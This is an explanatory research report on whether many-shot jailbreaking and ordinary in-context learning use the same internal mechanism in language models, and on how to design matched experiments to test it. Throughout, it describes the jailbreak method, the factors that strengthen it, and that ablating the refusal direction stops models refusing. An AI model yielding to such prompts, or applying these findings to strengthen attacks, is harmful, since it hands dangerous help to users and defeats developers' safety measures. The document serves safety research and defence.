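# Testing whether harmful and benign in-context learning share a mechanism

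## What it means for two kinds of in-context learning to share a mechanism

In-context learning happens when examples in a prompt change a language model's behaviour without changing its weights. Given the prompt "banana: yellow, grass: green, blood: red, sky:", a capable model answers "blue", although the prompt contains no instruction to name colours. Each worked example is called a demonstration, or shot. A list of English words with their French translations similarly leads a model to translate. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), in-context learning also helps with summarisation, arithmetic and reasoning. The demonstrations for all these tasks are benign, meaning that both the request and the response are harmless.

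The same ability has a harmful use. In a harmful demonstration, the assistant complies with a harmful request or gives a harmful answer. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with a long invented dialogue of such demonstrations and ends with a real request that the model would normally refuse. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tried this on Anthropic's chat model Claude 2.0 and on four models from other developers. For requests for deceptive content, Claude 2.0's compliance rate (the share of harmful test requests that a model does not refuse) rose from 0.39% after one demonstration to 5.86% after 16, 36.72% after 64 and 72.66% after 205.

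To test whether the harmful dialogue works on a model through the same internal mechanism as the list of colours, an experimenter needs a benign comparator task. Demonstrations must measurably change the model's behaviour on that task, or there is no learning to compare. No published study appears to run the full matched comparison inside a single model. Much of the available evidence comes from experiments designed to answer related questions, and it bears on this one only indirectly.

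### The parts of a transformer that the tests touch

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. Every layer adds its output to this vector, which is called the residual stream.

Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones. Each layer runs several heads in parallel and, as *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) sets out, sums their outputs into the residual stream. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the vector at each position separately, so any effect the demonstrations have on the final answer must pass through attention heads at some point. This is why most of the tests target heads. MLP layers may still do much of the computation, for instance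 in getting from "sky" and "name the colour" to "blue".

Because the contributions add up, an experimenter can change one and leave the rest in place. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing it with zero or the component's average output. Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run of the model (the recipient) with the corresponding activation from another run (the donor) and measures how the output changes. A circuit is a small set of components that such interventions show to cause a behaviour.

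An induction head is an attention head with a known function. It attends from the current token to whatever followed that token earlier in the text and makes the same continuation more likely, so after "…[A][B]…[A]" it promotes [B], whatever A and B are. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how it works together with a head in an earlier layer. The earlier head copies into each position the identity of the token before it, and the induction head uses that information to find the right place to attend. They also argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size, but they rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models and as medium and correlational for large ones. That evidence is too weak to assume that induction heads drive many-shot jailbreaking in a modern chat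 model.

Other heads seem to work at the level of the whole task. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues found that a model can condense a set of demonstrations into a task vector, an internal vector that summarises the task. A function vector is a task vector that the experimenter builds by summing the average outputs of a few heads selected for their causal effect, called function-vector heads. That work used prompts with about ten demonstrations, and we don't yet know whether the account holds for several hundred.

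The refusal direction belongs to the safety side. To find it, researchers average the residual stream over a set of harmful requests, average it again over a set of harmless ones, and subtract:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that one such direction mediates refusal in 13 open-weight chat models. According to the summary in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), adding the direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it stops the model from refusing harmful ones. Later work has found several directions instead of one, so the single direction is best treated as a first approximation.

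### The power-law comparison of 2024

The main published argument for a common mechanism rests on the shape of two sets of curves. A compliance rate that sits near zero for the first dozen demonstrations can hide a good deal of change, so Anil and colleagues also recorded the probability that the model assigned to particular harmful responses. They took the negative logarithm of that probability, which falls as the response becomes likelier, and averaged it over many requests. With n demonstrations in the prompt, the average followed a power law:

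−E[log P(harmful response | n demonstrations)] = C·n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve, α sets the speed of learning, and K is the floor that the curve approaches as n grows. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes. If α were also 0.5, going from 4 demonstrations to 16 would halve the quantity, and going from 16 to 64 would halve it again.

Anil and colleagues then measured ordinary in-context learning on six datasets unrelated to safety (LogiQA, TruthfulQA, Winogrande, TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and CREAK) and found power laws there too. They hypothesised that similar mechanisms underlie the attack and ordinary in-context learning, but claimed only "some evidence" for this. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company's plain-language summary, adds that the attack can be seen as a special case of in-context learning. That is true by the usual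 definition, which doesn't specify what happens inside the model.

The resemblance is some evidence for a shared mechanism. Harmful behaviour increased gradually with the number of examples, when it could have appeared all at once at some threshold or levelled off after a few. The exponents were similar across four categories of harmful request with little content in common. Larger models also needed fewer harmful demonstrations to reach a given probability of success, as one would expect if the attack draws on general in-context learning, which larger models also tend to be better at.

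The best reason for caution comes from a toy model in the paper's appendix. The model is a single attention head that reads one vector from the end of each demonstration, averages them, and writes the average onto the final question. This average differs from its long-run value for two reasons. First, some of the head's attention goes to the marker at the start of the text, though this share shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Second, the demonstrations differ from one another. For example, "blood: red" contributes a little of "say red" along with "name the colour", and these example-specific contributions cancel out only gradually.

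In their April 2024 preprint, Anil and colleagues derived an exponent of 1 from the start marker and an exponent of 1/2 from the quirks, because the error of an average shrinks as 1/√n. The version in the NeurIPS proceedings takes the expected success rate over randomly drawn prompts. The 1/√n errors then average to zero, leaving a smaller term of order 1/n, so both sources give an exponent of 1. Even in a fully specified theoretical model, then, two different causes inside one head produce the same curve. The curve therefore can't be used to distinguish one head that averages every kind of demonstration from two heads, where one averages harmful dialogues and the other averages everything else.

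A difference in training also weakens the comparison. The harmful curves for Claude 2.0 come from the safety-trained model, while the curves for the six benign datasets come from the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned to make it. The two sets of curves therefore differ in training as well as content. The findings on model size don't match either. For the attack, Anil and colleagues report that larger models have larger exponents. On two benign datasets, TruthfulQA and the arithmetic set GSM8K, they fit the results accurately with a formula whose exponent does not depend on model size, and that formula did not seem to hold for their test of psychopathic answers. Those fits come from an older family of models and cover only a few datasets, so the mismatch at most hints at different mechanisms.

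Other theories yield other curves. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, study models that take images as well as text, and treat each demonstration as a piece of evidence about whether the model is in a "safe" or a "harmful" mode. If every harmful demonstration adds the same average evidence a, then after k of them

P(harmful mode) = σ(log(λ/(1−λ)) + k·a)

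where λ is the prior probability of the harmful mode and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Near the top of the S, the remaining gap closes exponentially in k, much faster than any power of k. Zhang and colleagues report that experiments on several models bear out the predicted trends. A rising compliance rate fits either account over a limited range, and neither formula identifies the heads that do the work.

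### Three things that "shared" can mean

People who claim that two behaviours share a mechanism may mean that the same components produce both, that the model forms the same internal representation in both cases, or that it carries out the same computation. One of these claims can easily be true while another is false, as harmless tasks alone can show.

A single head could average over the demonstrations in two different prompts, one pairing fruits with their colours and the other pairing them with their French names. It would write a vector that amounts to "name the colour" in the first prompt and "translate" in the second. The component and the computation would be the same, but the two representations may have little in common. Olsson and colleagues give examples of this kind, in which heads that copy text literally also take part in translation.

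If a written instruction to name the colour of each item replaced the colour demonstrations, the model might arrive at much the same "name the colour" vector with no demonstrations to average over. Two different computations, quite possibly in different heads, would then produce a shared representation. A model could also have two induction heads in different layers, one active on punctuation and layout and the other on content words. Both heads would perform the same computation, completing [A][B]…[A] with [B], yet an experimenter could remove either one and leave the other working.

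Ablation provides evidence about whether harmful and benign learning share components, and comparing task vectors provides evidence about whether they share representations. Showing that they share a computation is harder, because it requires patching at many sites or mapping the whole circuit to show that the parts interact in the same way. Finding that both kinds of learning depend on the same ten heads would be useful, but it would not show that the model represents "comply with harmful requests" as just another task.

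### Four hypotheses

If the two kinds of learning fully share a mechanism, refusal is one default behaviour among many. A model asked about the sky would normally reply in a full sentence, but the colour demonstrations make it answer with a single word. Harmful demonstrations override refusal through the same computation from start to finish, using the same components and the same kind of task vector.

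A second possibility is that the model learns the pattern from harmful demonstrations just as it learns any other, but a separate process pushes towards refusal, and the answer depends on which is stronger. Several findings point this way. Anil and colleagues found that safety training made harmful answers less likely at the outset but did not change the exponent α, as one might expect if training strengthened refusal without affecting the learning. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* studied four models and found that some adopt the formatting of the demonstrations even in their refusals, so the learning evidently continues while they refuse, but that others drop every signal from the context once they refuse. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) used ablation to identify some attention heads that suppress harmful output and others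 that promote it. That experiment concerned a different jailbreak, which exploits a model's tendency to continue a text, so its relevance to many-shot prompts is an inference.

The two processes might also be separate from the beginning. Colour naming could work by matching words to words, while a harmful dialogue could act through entirely different heads to change the model's picture of what sort of assistant is speaking. Zhang and colleagues fitted mixtures of one to four clusters to the internal states of the model Qwen3-VL-8B under different prompts, and found that two clusters fitted best. This doesn't show that there are two mechanisms, since one set of heads could produce both clusters.

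The last hypothesis is that the attack involves no learning from the demonstrations. Safety training may hold less well in very long prompts, in which case any filler of the same length would also work. This is worth testing because *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) measured attack success with harmless question-and-answer pairs and even Lorem Ipsum text as the filler. But length alone would not predict a result from Anil and colleagues, who found that demonstrations from the single category of discrimination failed to elicit deceptive content, while demonstrations from a broad mix of other categories succeeded.

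The table lists what each hypothesis predicts in its pure form. These predictions follow from the definitions, and a real model may well show a mixture. "Vector similarity" means the angle between the task vectors from the two kinds of prompt.

| Hypothesis | Behaviour | Patching | Vector similarity | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | Both tasks improve with more demonstrations and respond alike to changes in their order, variety and format | The same layers and positions carry the effect in both tasks; benign and harmful donors can partly stand in for each other | High, beyond what a common format would produce | Removing the heads that matter most for either task impairs both to a similar degree |
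| Shared learning, separate refusal | The model picks up the pattern in both tasks, but compliance lags behind; demonstrated formatting can appear inside refusals | States that carry the demonstrated pattern transfer between tasks; states that carry the refusal decision affect only harmful requests | High once the experimenter removes the part along the refusal direction | Removing learning heads impairs both tasks; removing refusal heads raises compliance and leaves the comparator task alone |
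| Separate mechanisms | The curves may look alike, but some changes to the demonstrations affect only one task | Different sites matter for each task; donors from the other task do little | No higher than for two unrelated tasks | Double dissociation: one set of heads matters only for harmful learning, another only for benign |
| Long context alone | Compliance rises with prompt length, whatever text fills the prompt | A donor with neutral filler raises compliance as much as a donor of equal length with harmful demonstrations | The vector from harmful demonstrations resembles the one from filler, not the comparator's | Removing learning heads impairs the comparator task and leaves compliance unchanged |

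The two possibilities that are hardest to tell apart are separate mechanisms and shared learning with separate refusal. Removing only refusal heads will change the results on harmful requests but not on the comparator task, which has no refusal to overcome. This doesn't show that the mechanisms are separate, because the result would be the same whether or not the two tasks share their learning heads. Only a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs only the first task and damage to another part impairs only the second, would be strong evidence for separate mechanisms, and both parts must be ones that respond to demonstrations.

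High vector similarity also calls for caution. Two prompts in the same dialogue format, with answers of similar length and tone, will produce similar internal states for reasons unrelated to harm or learning. The criterion in the table is therefore similarity beyond what a shared format would produce, and interpreting the result depends heavily on how closely the two sets of demonstrations match.

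### Why the answer matters for defences

If harmful and benign in-context learning share a mechanism, a defence that suppresses it will also damage useful learning from examples. Anil and colleagues warned that if the circuits behind the attack also underlie general in-context learning, protecting a model without reducing its abilities "may prove challenging". If refusal is a separate process, developers can try to strengthen it without interfering with in-context learning.

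Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning, even on examples of the attack itself, delayed the jailbreak but did not reduce the exponent. A later result is encouraging in practice. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller open-weight model, on about 4,000 examples that mixed many-shot attacks ending in a proper response with ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence tasks. The relation between the number of demonstrations and jailbreak success became much flatter. For insulting replies, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so further demonstrations no longer helped the attack. The model could still learn a benign task, labeling the digits of a string as odd or even, from examples alone.

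The experiment does not show that the two kinds of learning are separable. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and it may have taught the model to recognise an attack and refuse while leaving a shared learning mechanism intact. The training mix also included number-sequence tasks specifically to preserve in-context learning. The tests stopped at 48 demonstrations, well short of the hundreds that Anil and colleagues used. Developers may therefore be able to weaken the attack without knowing how it works, but they would not know which benign abilities were at risk or whether a longer prompt would make the attack work again.

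## Building matched sets of harmful and benign demonstrations

Suppose an experimenter compares two prompts. One contains a hundred demonstrations in which the assistant gives long answers to requests for help with fraud, and the other contains a hundred items like "grass: green". If different attention heads matter in the two prompts, the cause could be harmfulness, but it could also be length, subject, layout or authorship, since the prompts differ in all of these. Statisticians call such an extra difference a confound. A confound can also create a false similarity, as when both prompts share a dialogue format.

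Research on ordinary in-context learning gives good reason to worry about the surface features of demonstrations. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones, and performance dropped only slightly. Much of the benefit came from showing the model the set of possible labels, the kind of input to expect and the overall format. When a model did not know the possible labels, even random English words worked better than no labels. However, in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) cite work by Yoo and colleagues (2022) in which correct labels mattered a good deal for some models and prompts. Experimenters still can't assume that a model learns what they intended a demonstration to teach.

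### Topic and style

Requests about weapons and requests about cooking will produce different activations however the assistant responds, and this difference is easily mistaken for a difference in how the model learns. But if every demonstration in both sets is about medicines, the two task vectors may look alike because both encode that topic. To address both problems, researchers can draw the two sets from the same range of subjects and add a third set on those subjects that teaches an unrelated task. Similarity between the harmful and benign task vectors is then evidence of a shared mechanism only if it exceeds their similarity to the third set's vector.

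The harmful and benign sets need to cover a similarly wide range of subjects, because a narrow set of harmful demonstrations can fail where a broad one succeeds, as the discrimination and deception results showed. They also need to match in how closely the demonstrations relate to the final request. On HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations from the same category as the final request seemed to strengthen the attack, especially when there were few of them. Colour demonstrations followed by a colour question are therefore a poor match for demonstrations about fraud followed by a question about drugs. To check the match, the experimenter can have a person or a second model label the subject of every request and then compare the counts.

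Style covers sentence structure, tone and directness. If the harmful requests are blunt one-line questions and the benign ones are chatty paragraphs, the model may respond only to bluntness. Rewriting each harmful request as a harmless one with the same sentence structure removes most of this difference. But if both sets follow one template, the template may account for any similarity between the sets. Comparing sentence lengths, punctuation and the share of questions and commands will reveal most mismatches in style.

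### Length and output format

A hundred demonstrations with 300-token answers make a far longer prompt than a hundred with one-token answers. The longer prompt spreads attention over more positions, and its length alone may weaken the effect of safety training. This difference in length could create a false difference between a harmful set with long answers and a benign set with short ones. If both prompts are very long, their length could also create a false similarity, because the model may perform worse on any text that long.

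Lengths should match in tokens, counted with the tested model's tokenizer, since texts with the same number of characters can have different numbers of tokens. The experimenter should compare the full distributions of request and response lengths separately, not just the averages. Length also affects scoring. Anil and colleagues summed the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in an answer, so an answer twice as long scores roughly twice as high. If the floor K is zero, this raises the curve on log-log axes without changing its slope, so slopes can be compared between tasks with short and long answers. Heights can't be compared unless the experimenter divides by the number of tokens.

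Output format includes the speaker tags, opening phrases, headings and numbered lists. When Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant tags, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", the height of the power-law curve changed substantially but its slope did not. If they had used one set of tags for harmful demonstrations and another for benign ones, the resulting difference in height would have looked like an effect of the harmful content.

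They also computed the average difference between the model's activations at user tags and at assistant tags, then replaced the tags in other conversations with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the activations at these words came to align with the roles the words stood for. Early demonstrations in an unfamiliar format therefore teach the format as well as the task, whether or not the content is harmful. The harmful and benign sets should use the same template, preferably the model's normal one. Repeating the experiment with a second template shows how much of any similarity between harmful and benign learning depends on the first template.

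### Who wrote the responses, and how probable they are

Researchers can rarely get harmful responses from the safety-trained model they are testing, so they generate them with another model that does not refuse. If the benign responses come from people or from the tested model, the harmful and benign sets have different authors. The tested model may then respond to the other model's vocabulary or to a drop in quality.

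The obvious solution is to have one model write both sets. Dai and Patel used an "abliterated" version of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, altered so that it no longer refuses. One small problem is that the ordinary GPT-OSS-20B was also one of their four test models, so it read text from a closely related model while the other three did not. This doesn't bias the comparison of harmful with benign responses within one model, but it may affect comparisons between models. A single model's writing style can also make the two sets look alike, which is another reason to include an unrelated task written by the same model.

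Even with the same author, harmful and benign responses may differ in how strongly the tested model expects them. The usual measure is the average log-probability per token:

s = (1/T) · Σ log P(token t | all earlier tokens)

The sum runs over all T tokens in the response. A value near zero means the text was easy for the model to predict. If only the harmful set is surprising, heads that respond to any surprising text will look like heads for harmful learning. If both sets are equally surprising, those heads may make harmful and benign learning look alike.

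To match on probability, the experimenter generates more demonstrations than needed, scores them, and keeps harmful and benign pairs with similar values of s. Requests and responses need separate scores, because an odd request with a predictable answer can have the same total as a plain request with an odd answer. The score also changes with position, so a harmful response that is very surprising at the start of a prompt will be much less surprising after fifty others like it. Two sets can match when each demonstration is scored in isolation but differ when scored in the full prompt, so the experimenter should compare them both ways.

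A simple classifier can test all these matches together. It is trained to predict which set a demonstration came from, using only surface features such as token counts, punctuation, list markers, common function words and log-probability. Accuracy near 50% on held-out demonstrations suggests a good match. Accuracy of 80% means that the tested model could separate the sets by surface features alone, and the classifier's largest weights show which features to fix. The features must exclude content words, since the harm lies largely in those. Accuracy near 50% does not rule out differences in features that the experimenter forgot to include.

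### The ceiling problem

A chat model already answers almost every harmless request, so 64 demonstrations of an assistant helping with recipes and spreadsheets have no measurable effect on whether it complies. Ordinary helpful exchanges therefore can't serve as the comparison task, however well they match the harmful set.

This ceiling can also produce a false result, by making heads that serve both kinds of learning appear to serve only harmful learning. Suppose an experimenter removes ten heads, and compliance with harmful requests falls from 60% to 20% while compliance with benign requests stays at 100%. The model already complied with the benign requests before it saw any demonstrations, so those requests could not have revealed damage to its benign learning.

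Anil and colleagues observed a related effect during fine-tuning. They trained a model to give benign responses whatever the prompt contained, and measured how the probability of benign answers rose with more benign demonstrations. The slope of that curve fell to zero as training went on, because the model had learned the distribution of benign answers and examples of them no longer helped. An experimenter who used benign answers as the comparator on such a model would be looking for the mechanism of an effect that no longer exists.

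The comparator must therefore teach something the model doesn't already do. It could be an invented format, such as ending every reply with the number of sentences in it, or a reversed label, such as calling favourable film reviews "negative". The reversed label usefully works against a strong expectation, but it requires the model to learn which label goes with which input, and Min and colleagues found that their models relied surprisingly little on that pairing. A learning curve will show whether the tested model learns the task.

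The benign effect should also be about as large as the harmful one, since an intervention that only partly reduces a large effect can eliminate a small one. Log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), are a better scale for this comparison than percentages, which bunch up near 0 and 100. Claude 2.0's rise in compliance with deceptive requests, from 0.39% to 72.66%, is a shift of about 6.5 in log-odds. A comparator that rises from 50% to 90% shifts by only 2.2, about a third as much. The 6.5 is imprecise because 0.39% is one answer in 256.

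An invented format may be too easy to learn. Dai and Patel began every demonstrated response with "Answer:". With 64 demonstrations, half of them harmful, Llama-3.1-8B copied the prefix in at least 86% of its replies, while its compliance rate in the matching test without the prefix rose by only 7 percentage points. Using fewer format demonstrations would even out the effects but make the prompts unequal in length. The experimenter can pad the shorter prompts with neutral text or choose a harder format. Padding is simpler, but the added text needs its own controls.

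### Crossing the request with the response

A factorial design separates the effect of a harmful request from the effect of an assistant that complies. It uses four sets of demonstrations, one for each combination of request (harmful or benign) and response (compliance or refusal). All four sets should have the same number of demonstrations and end with the same harmful test requests.

| Demonstrations | Label | How they compare with the chat model's usual behaviour |
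|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, compliant response | HC | They contradict it |
| Harmful request, refusing response | HR | They agree with it |
| Benign request, compliant response | BC | They agree with it |
| Benign request, refusing response | BR | They contradict it |

Let Y be the log-odds that the model complies with the test requests after each kind of demonstration. Y(HC) − Y(HR) isolates the effect of the assistant complying rather than refusing, because the requests are the same. Y(HC) − Y(BC) isolates the effect of the requests being harmful, because the assistant complies in both sets. Y(BC) − Y(BR) measures the effect of benign demonstrations that the assistant generally does as it is told. Y(HR) − Y(BR) measures the effect of harmful subject matter when the assistant always refuses.

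The interaction is usually the most informative quantity:

[Y(HC) − Y(HR)] − [Y(BC) − Y(BR)]

The interaction measures how much more compliance in the demonstrations matters when the requests are harmful. If the model learned only a general rule of compliance, the interaction would be zero. Suppose the model's compliance rate is 50% after HC, 5% after HR, 10% after BC and 5% after BR. Switching the demonstrations from refusal to compliance then raises the log-odds of compliance by 2.9 with harmful requests and 0.7 with benign ones. The interaction is the difference, 2.2, so most of the effect is specific to harmful requests.

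The design also needs a condition with no demonstrations. Without it, a gap between HC and HR could mean that compliant examples weakened refusal or that refusing examples strengthened it. In Dai and Patel's tests, compliance with harmful requests without demonstrations ranged from 10.3% for GPT-OSS-20B to 33.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Refusals tend to be short and alike, so comparing them with detailed answers reintroduces the confounds of length and style. The experimenter can ask the writing model for longer refusals that give reasons and vary in wording, then check them like any other set. Perfect matching is unlikely, since long refusals are a little unusual.

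Anil and colleagues built a similar grid when they tested whether fine-tuning could stop the attack. They crossed benign and harmful questions with benign and harmful answers, so their grid includes a benign question with a harmful answer, which the design above lacks. The grid let them follow each kind of demonstration through training, but it would not isolate the effect of harm. The benign answers came from existing preference datasets, while a model without safety training wrote the harmful ones, so the two sets differed in who wrote them as well as in harmfulness. They also tested each kind of demonstration on its own kind of final question and answer, whereas the contrasts above require the same test for every kind.

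### Three pools of benign demonstrations

Dai and Patel offer the most careful published example of such matching among the work discussed here. Their harmful requests came from RedTeam-2K, a collection of about 2,000. They used the larger model GPT-OSS-120B to keep only the explicitly harmful ones, which left 1,492 demonstrations after the abliterated model had written its answers. They set these against three pools of benign demonstrations:

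- Ordinary chat requests from UltraChat, a general conversation dataset. These are the least closely matched, because they differ from the harmful requests in topic and style.
- Borderline requests from OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse too much. They come close to unsafe subjects but are safe to answer, so they reduce the difference in topic.
- Benign rewrites of the RedTeam-2K requests. GPT-OSS-120B turned each harmful request into a safe one while keeping its general sentence structure. A request for instructions for making a weapon, for example, became a request for instructions for building a PC.

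To limit differences in length, they cut each demonstration, request and response together, to 2,000 characters. For the rewrites they lowered the limit to 1,500, which brought the lengths closer to those of the harmful pool. A cut-off shortens only the longest demonstrations, so the average lengths can still differ. It can also end a response in mid-sentence, which introduces another difference if it happens more often in one pool. The paper reports no matching on log-probability.

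The OR-Bench requests stay close to the harmful subjects but are phrased differently, while the rewrites keep the phrasing and change the subject. A result that holds with both pools is therefore hard to attribute to topic alone or phrasing alone. In three of the four models, compliance depended on the share of harmful demonstrations whichever pool was used, which Dai and Patel take as evidence that the models respond to the harmfulness of the request. The models could still be reacting to surprising responses, which none of the pools controls for.

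All three pools also show an assistant helping with requests it would normally help with. This suited Dai and Patel, who wanted to know whether benign compliance adds to harmful compliance or counteracts it. The pools would be good controls in a study of mechanism, but the ceiling problem makes them unsuitable as comparator tasks.

### Opposite answers to the same question

Multiple-choice questions about personality allow a much closer match. Anil and colleagues used yes/no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, with demonstrations in which the assistant gave the malevolent answer. An experimenter could build a second set from the same questions by reversing every answer. If "yes" and "no" are single tokens, each demonstration differs from its counterpart by one token, so the two sets have identical topics, style, length and format. This method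 also doesn't require another model to write responses.

The malevolent answer should be "yes" in about half of the items and "no" in the rest. If it were always the same word, the model could copy that word from the demonstrations without using the questions. The experimenter should also score the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", because this difference shows changes too small to flip the model's answer.

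A safety-trained model already gives the kind answers in the reversed set, so those demonstrations still have little room to change its behavior. The reversed set controls for the content of the questions, but it doesn't provide a benign case of learning to compare with the harmful one. For that comparison, the experimenter needs a third set about a harmless trait that the model normally denies, such as preferring rainy holidays to sunny ones. The questions in this set differ from the harmful ones but can have the same form and length, and the demonstrations teach the model something new.

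However, these items may not trigger refusal at all. A model that answers "yes" to an unpleasant statement about itself gives no one dangerous help, and a forced choice doesn't let it decline. Results for Claude 2.0 suggest that it resists these items less than harmful requests. With more than 128 demonstrations, it gave malevolent answers almost every time, whereas after 205 demonstrations it complied with only 39% to 73% of harmful requests, depending on the category. This is weak evidence, because one-word answers are hard to compare with answers of several paragraphs. A more direct check is to measure activation along the refusal direction at the final position of each prompt, for both personality items and harmful requests. If the personality items barely activate this direction, the experiment tests the assistant's apparent character, and its results may not apply to refusal.

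Pairing harmless questions with insulting answers offers a compromise. Anil and colleagues did this with 568 human-written questions. An experimenter could use the model that wrote the insults to write a second set of answers to the same questions, equal in length but in an odd, polite style. Both sets would be open-ended, and the insults would go against the tested model's training. But the tested model would have no reason to refuse the questions, so the test would cover only the harmfulness of the response.

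### Neutral text of equal length and probability

To measure the effect of a set of demonstrations, an experimenter also needs a prompt of the same length from which the model learns nothing relevant. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) needed such prompts for written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, they compared the heads a model uses for instructions with those it uses for demonstrations, and found that they were mostly different. They built neutral replacements for the instructions in three ways.

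One method builds a nonsense string that matches the probability of a real instruction token by token. For each token in the instruction, it finds tokens that would have nearly the same log-probability if they came next in the nonsense string, and picks one at random. The log-probabilities must be within 0.1 of each other, but the limit is widened if no token fits. The result has the same length as the instruction and nearly the same probability, but it reads like a jumble of code and words from several languages.

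Another method uses real text. The researchers scored about 65,000 short Wikipedia passages under each model. For each instruction, they collected at least 100 passages of the same or nearly the same length and kept those whose total log-probability was closest to the instruction's. The last method applies the same selection to instructions for other tasks.

The choice of neutral text determines what the comparison measures. Davidson and colleagues point out that an instruction for another task still signals that there is a task, so comparing against it helps to isolate the particular task. Nonsense and Wikipedia passages don't signal a task, so comparing against them also measures whatever the model does when it recognises any task at all. For harmful demonstrations, the equivalent baseline is a set of benign demonstrations of an unrelated task in the same dialogue format. Comparing with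 Wikipedia text would mix the effect of harm with the effects of dialogue and of learning from examples.

An older method keeps the demonstrations but shuffles their answers, so each input gets another input's answer. This works for naming capital cities, where shuffling destroys the task. It would work badly for harmful dialogues, because the requests would still be harmful and the answers would still be ones a safe assistant would not write.

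The matching is also harder for full-length prompts. Davidson and colleagues replaced instructions that rarely exceeded 64 tokens, while the longest prompts used by Anil and colleagues had nearly 70,000. Matching a passage to each demonstration separately is more practical than matching the whole prompt, but the experimenter must recheck the probabilities after combining the passages. Because probability depends on the model, each tested model needs its own neutral text.

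### When matching removes what is being studied

Safety training makes harmful compliance improbable. If experimenters require harmful and benign responses to be equally probable under the safety-trained model, they will discard the harmful responses that this training suppressed most. The remaining harmful responses may be mild or hedged. If harmful and benign learning then look alike, it may be because the harmful demonstrations contain little harm.

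The objection is stronger still if models weigh demonstrations as evidence, as Zhang and colleagues propose. In the usual Bayesian form, the evidence in one demonstration is

a = log P(demonstration | harmful mode) − log P(demonstration | safe mode)

Safety training lowers the probability of a harmful response in the safe mode, which increases *a*. On this view, a harmful demonstration changes the model's behaviour because a safe assistant would be very unlikely to produce it. Matching harmful and benign demonstrations on probability would then remove the cause of the effect along with the confound.

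A partial solution is to match harmful and benign responses on their average log-probability per token under the base model, before any safety training. Suppose a harmful and a benign response both average −1.2 under the base model, but −2.0 and −1.0 respectively under the chat model. The two are equally predictable as ordinary writing, and researchers can still study the gap of 1.0 under the chat model. That gap is not purely a safety effect, because later training also changes tone and layout. Many developers also do not release their base models.

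A better approach is to choose a benign comparison task that is improbable because it also goes against the model's training. Chat models are trained to answer in the language of the question and to help with harmless requests, so the demonstrations could show an assistant answering English questions in Finnish or politely declining to give recipes. The experimenter measures how probable each behaviour is without demonstrations and picks one that is about as improbable as harmful compliance. The two sets can then be matched on probability without discarding the most harmful responses.

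A benign habit that starts out as unlikely as harmful compliance may still be easier to teach through examples. Developers may train a model to keep refusing harmful requests under pressure, but they have little reason to stop it from switching to Finnish, so a few demonstrations may be enough to make it switch. Teaching a model to decline recipe requests has a different drawback, because it probably uses the same refusal direction as harmful learning, but pushes the model toward refusal instead of away from it. Any overlap with harmful learning could then come from refusal rather than from in-context learning.

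A positive result would also support a narrower claim. If harmful compliance and answering in Finnish depend on the same attention heads, but naming colours does not, the shared mechanism would be one for overriding trained habits. The experiment would not show that the attack relies on ordinary learning from examples. Testing whether it does requires two benign tasks in the same model, one that works against a trained habit, such as answering in Finnish, and one that only teaches a new task, such as naming colours.

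## Behavioural experiments that vary the demonstrations

An experimenter can test some of the hypotheses without looking inside a model, by changing the demonstrations and measuring how often the model complies with harmful requests. If demonstrations teach a general rule that the assistant does whatever the user asks, benign dialogues should raise compliance too. If prompt length alone weakens the effect of safety training, any text of the same length should raise compliance.

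Dai and Patel ran the most direct version of this test. They put benign and harmful demonstrations in the same prompt, with the assistant complying in all of them, and ended with a harmful request. Writing N_b for the number of benign demonstrations and N_h for the number of harmful ones, they compared three hypotheses about the probability P that the model complies:

- Under the total-count hypothesis, P depends only on N_b + N_h. An assistant helping with a recipe counts for as much as an assistant helping with fraud.
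- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, P depends only on N_h. The model already helps with benign requests, so more examples of this tell it nothing new.
- Under the joint-count hypothesis, P depends on both numbers separately. Benign demonstrations may raise compliance (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

The experiments used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B, and 1,404 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each request appeared twice in every condition, with a fresh random draw of demonstrations each time, giving 2,808 responses per condition. The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns in the conversation. A classifier called WildGuard judged whether each response was a refusal, and everything else counted as compliance, even if the answer was useless.

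### Changing the share of harmful demonstrations

To test the total-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel fixed the number of demonstrations at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 and set the harmful share to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If only the total matters, compliance at a given total should be the same at all five shares. A chi-squared test, which checks whether several rates differ by more than chance, rejected this for Llama, OLMo and Gemma at every total. Their compliance generally rose with the harmful share. GPT-OSS-20B barely responded to the demonstrations. The test still rejected the hypothesis for it at four of the six totals, though with this many responses even a small difference can be statistically significant.

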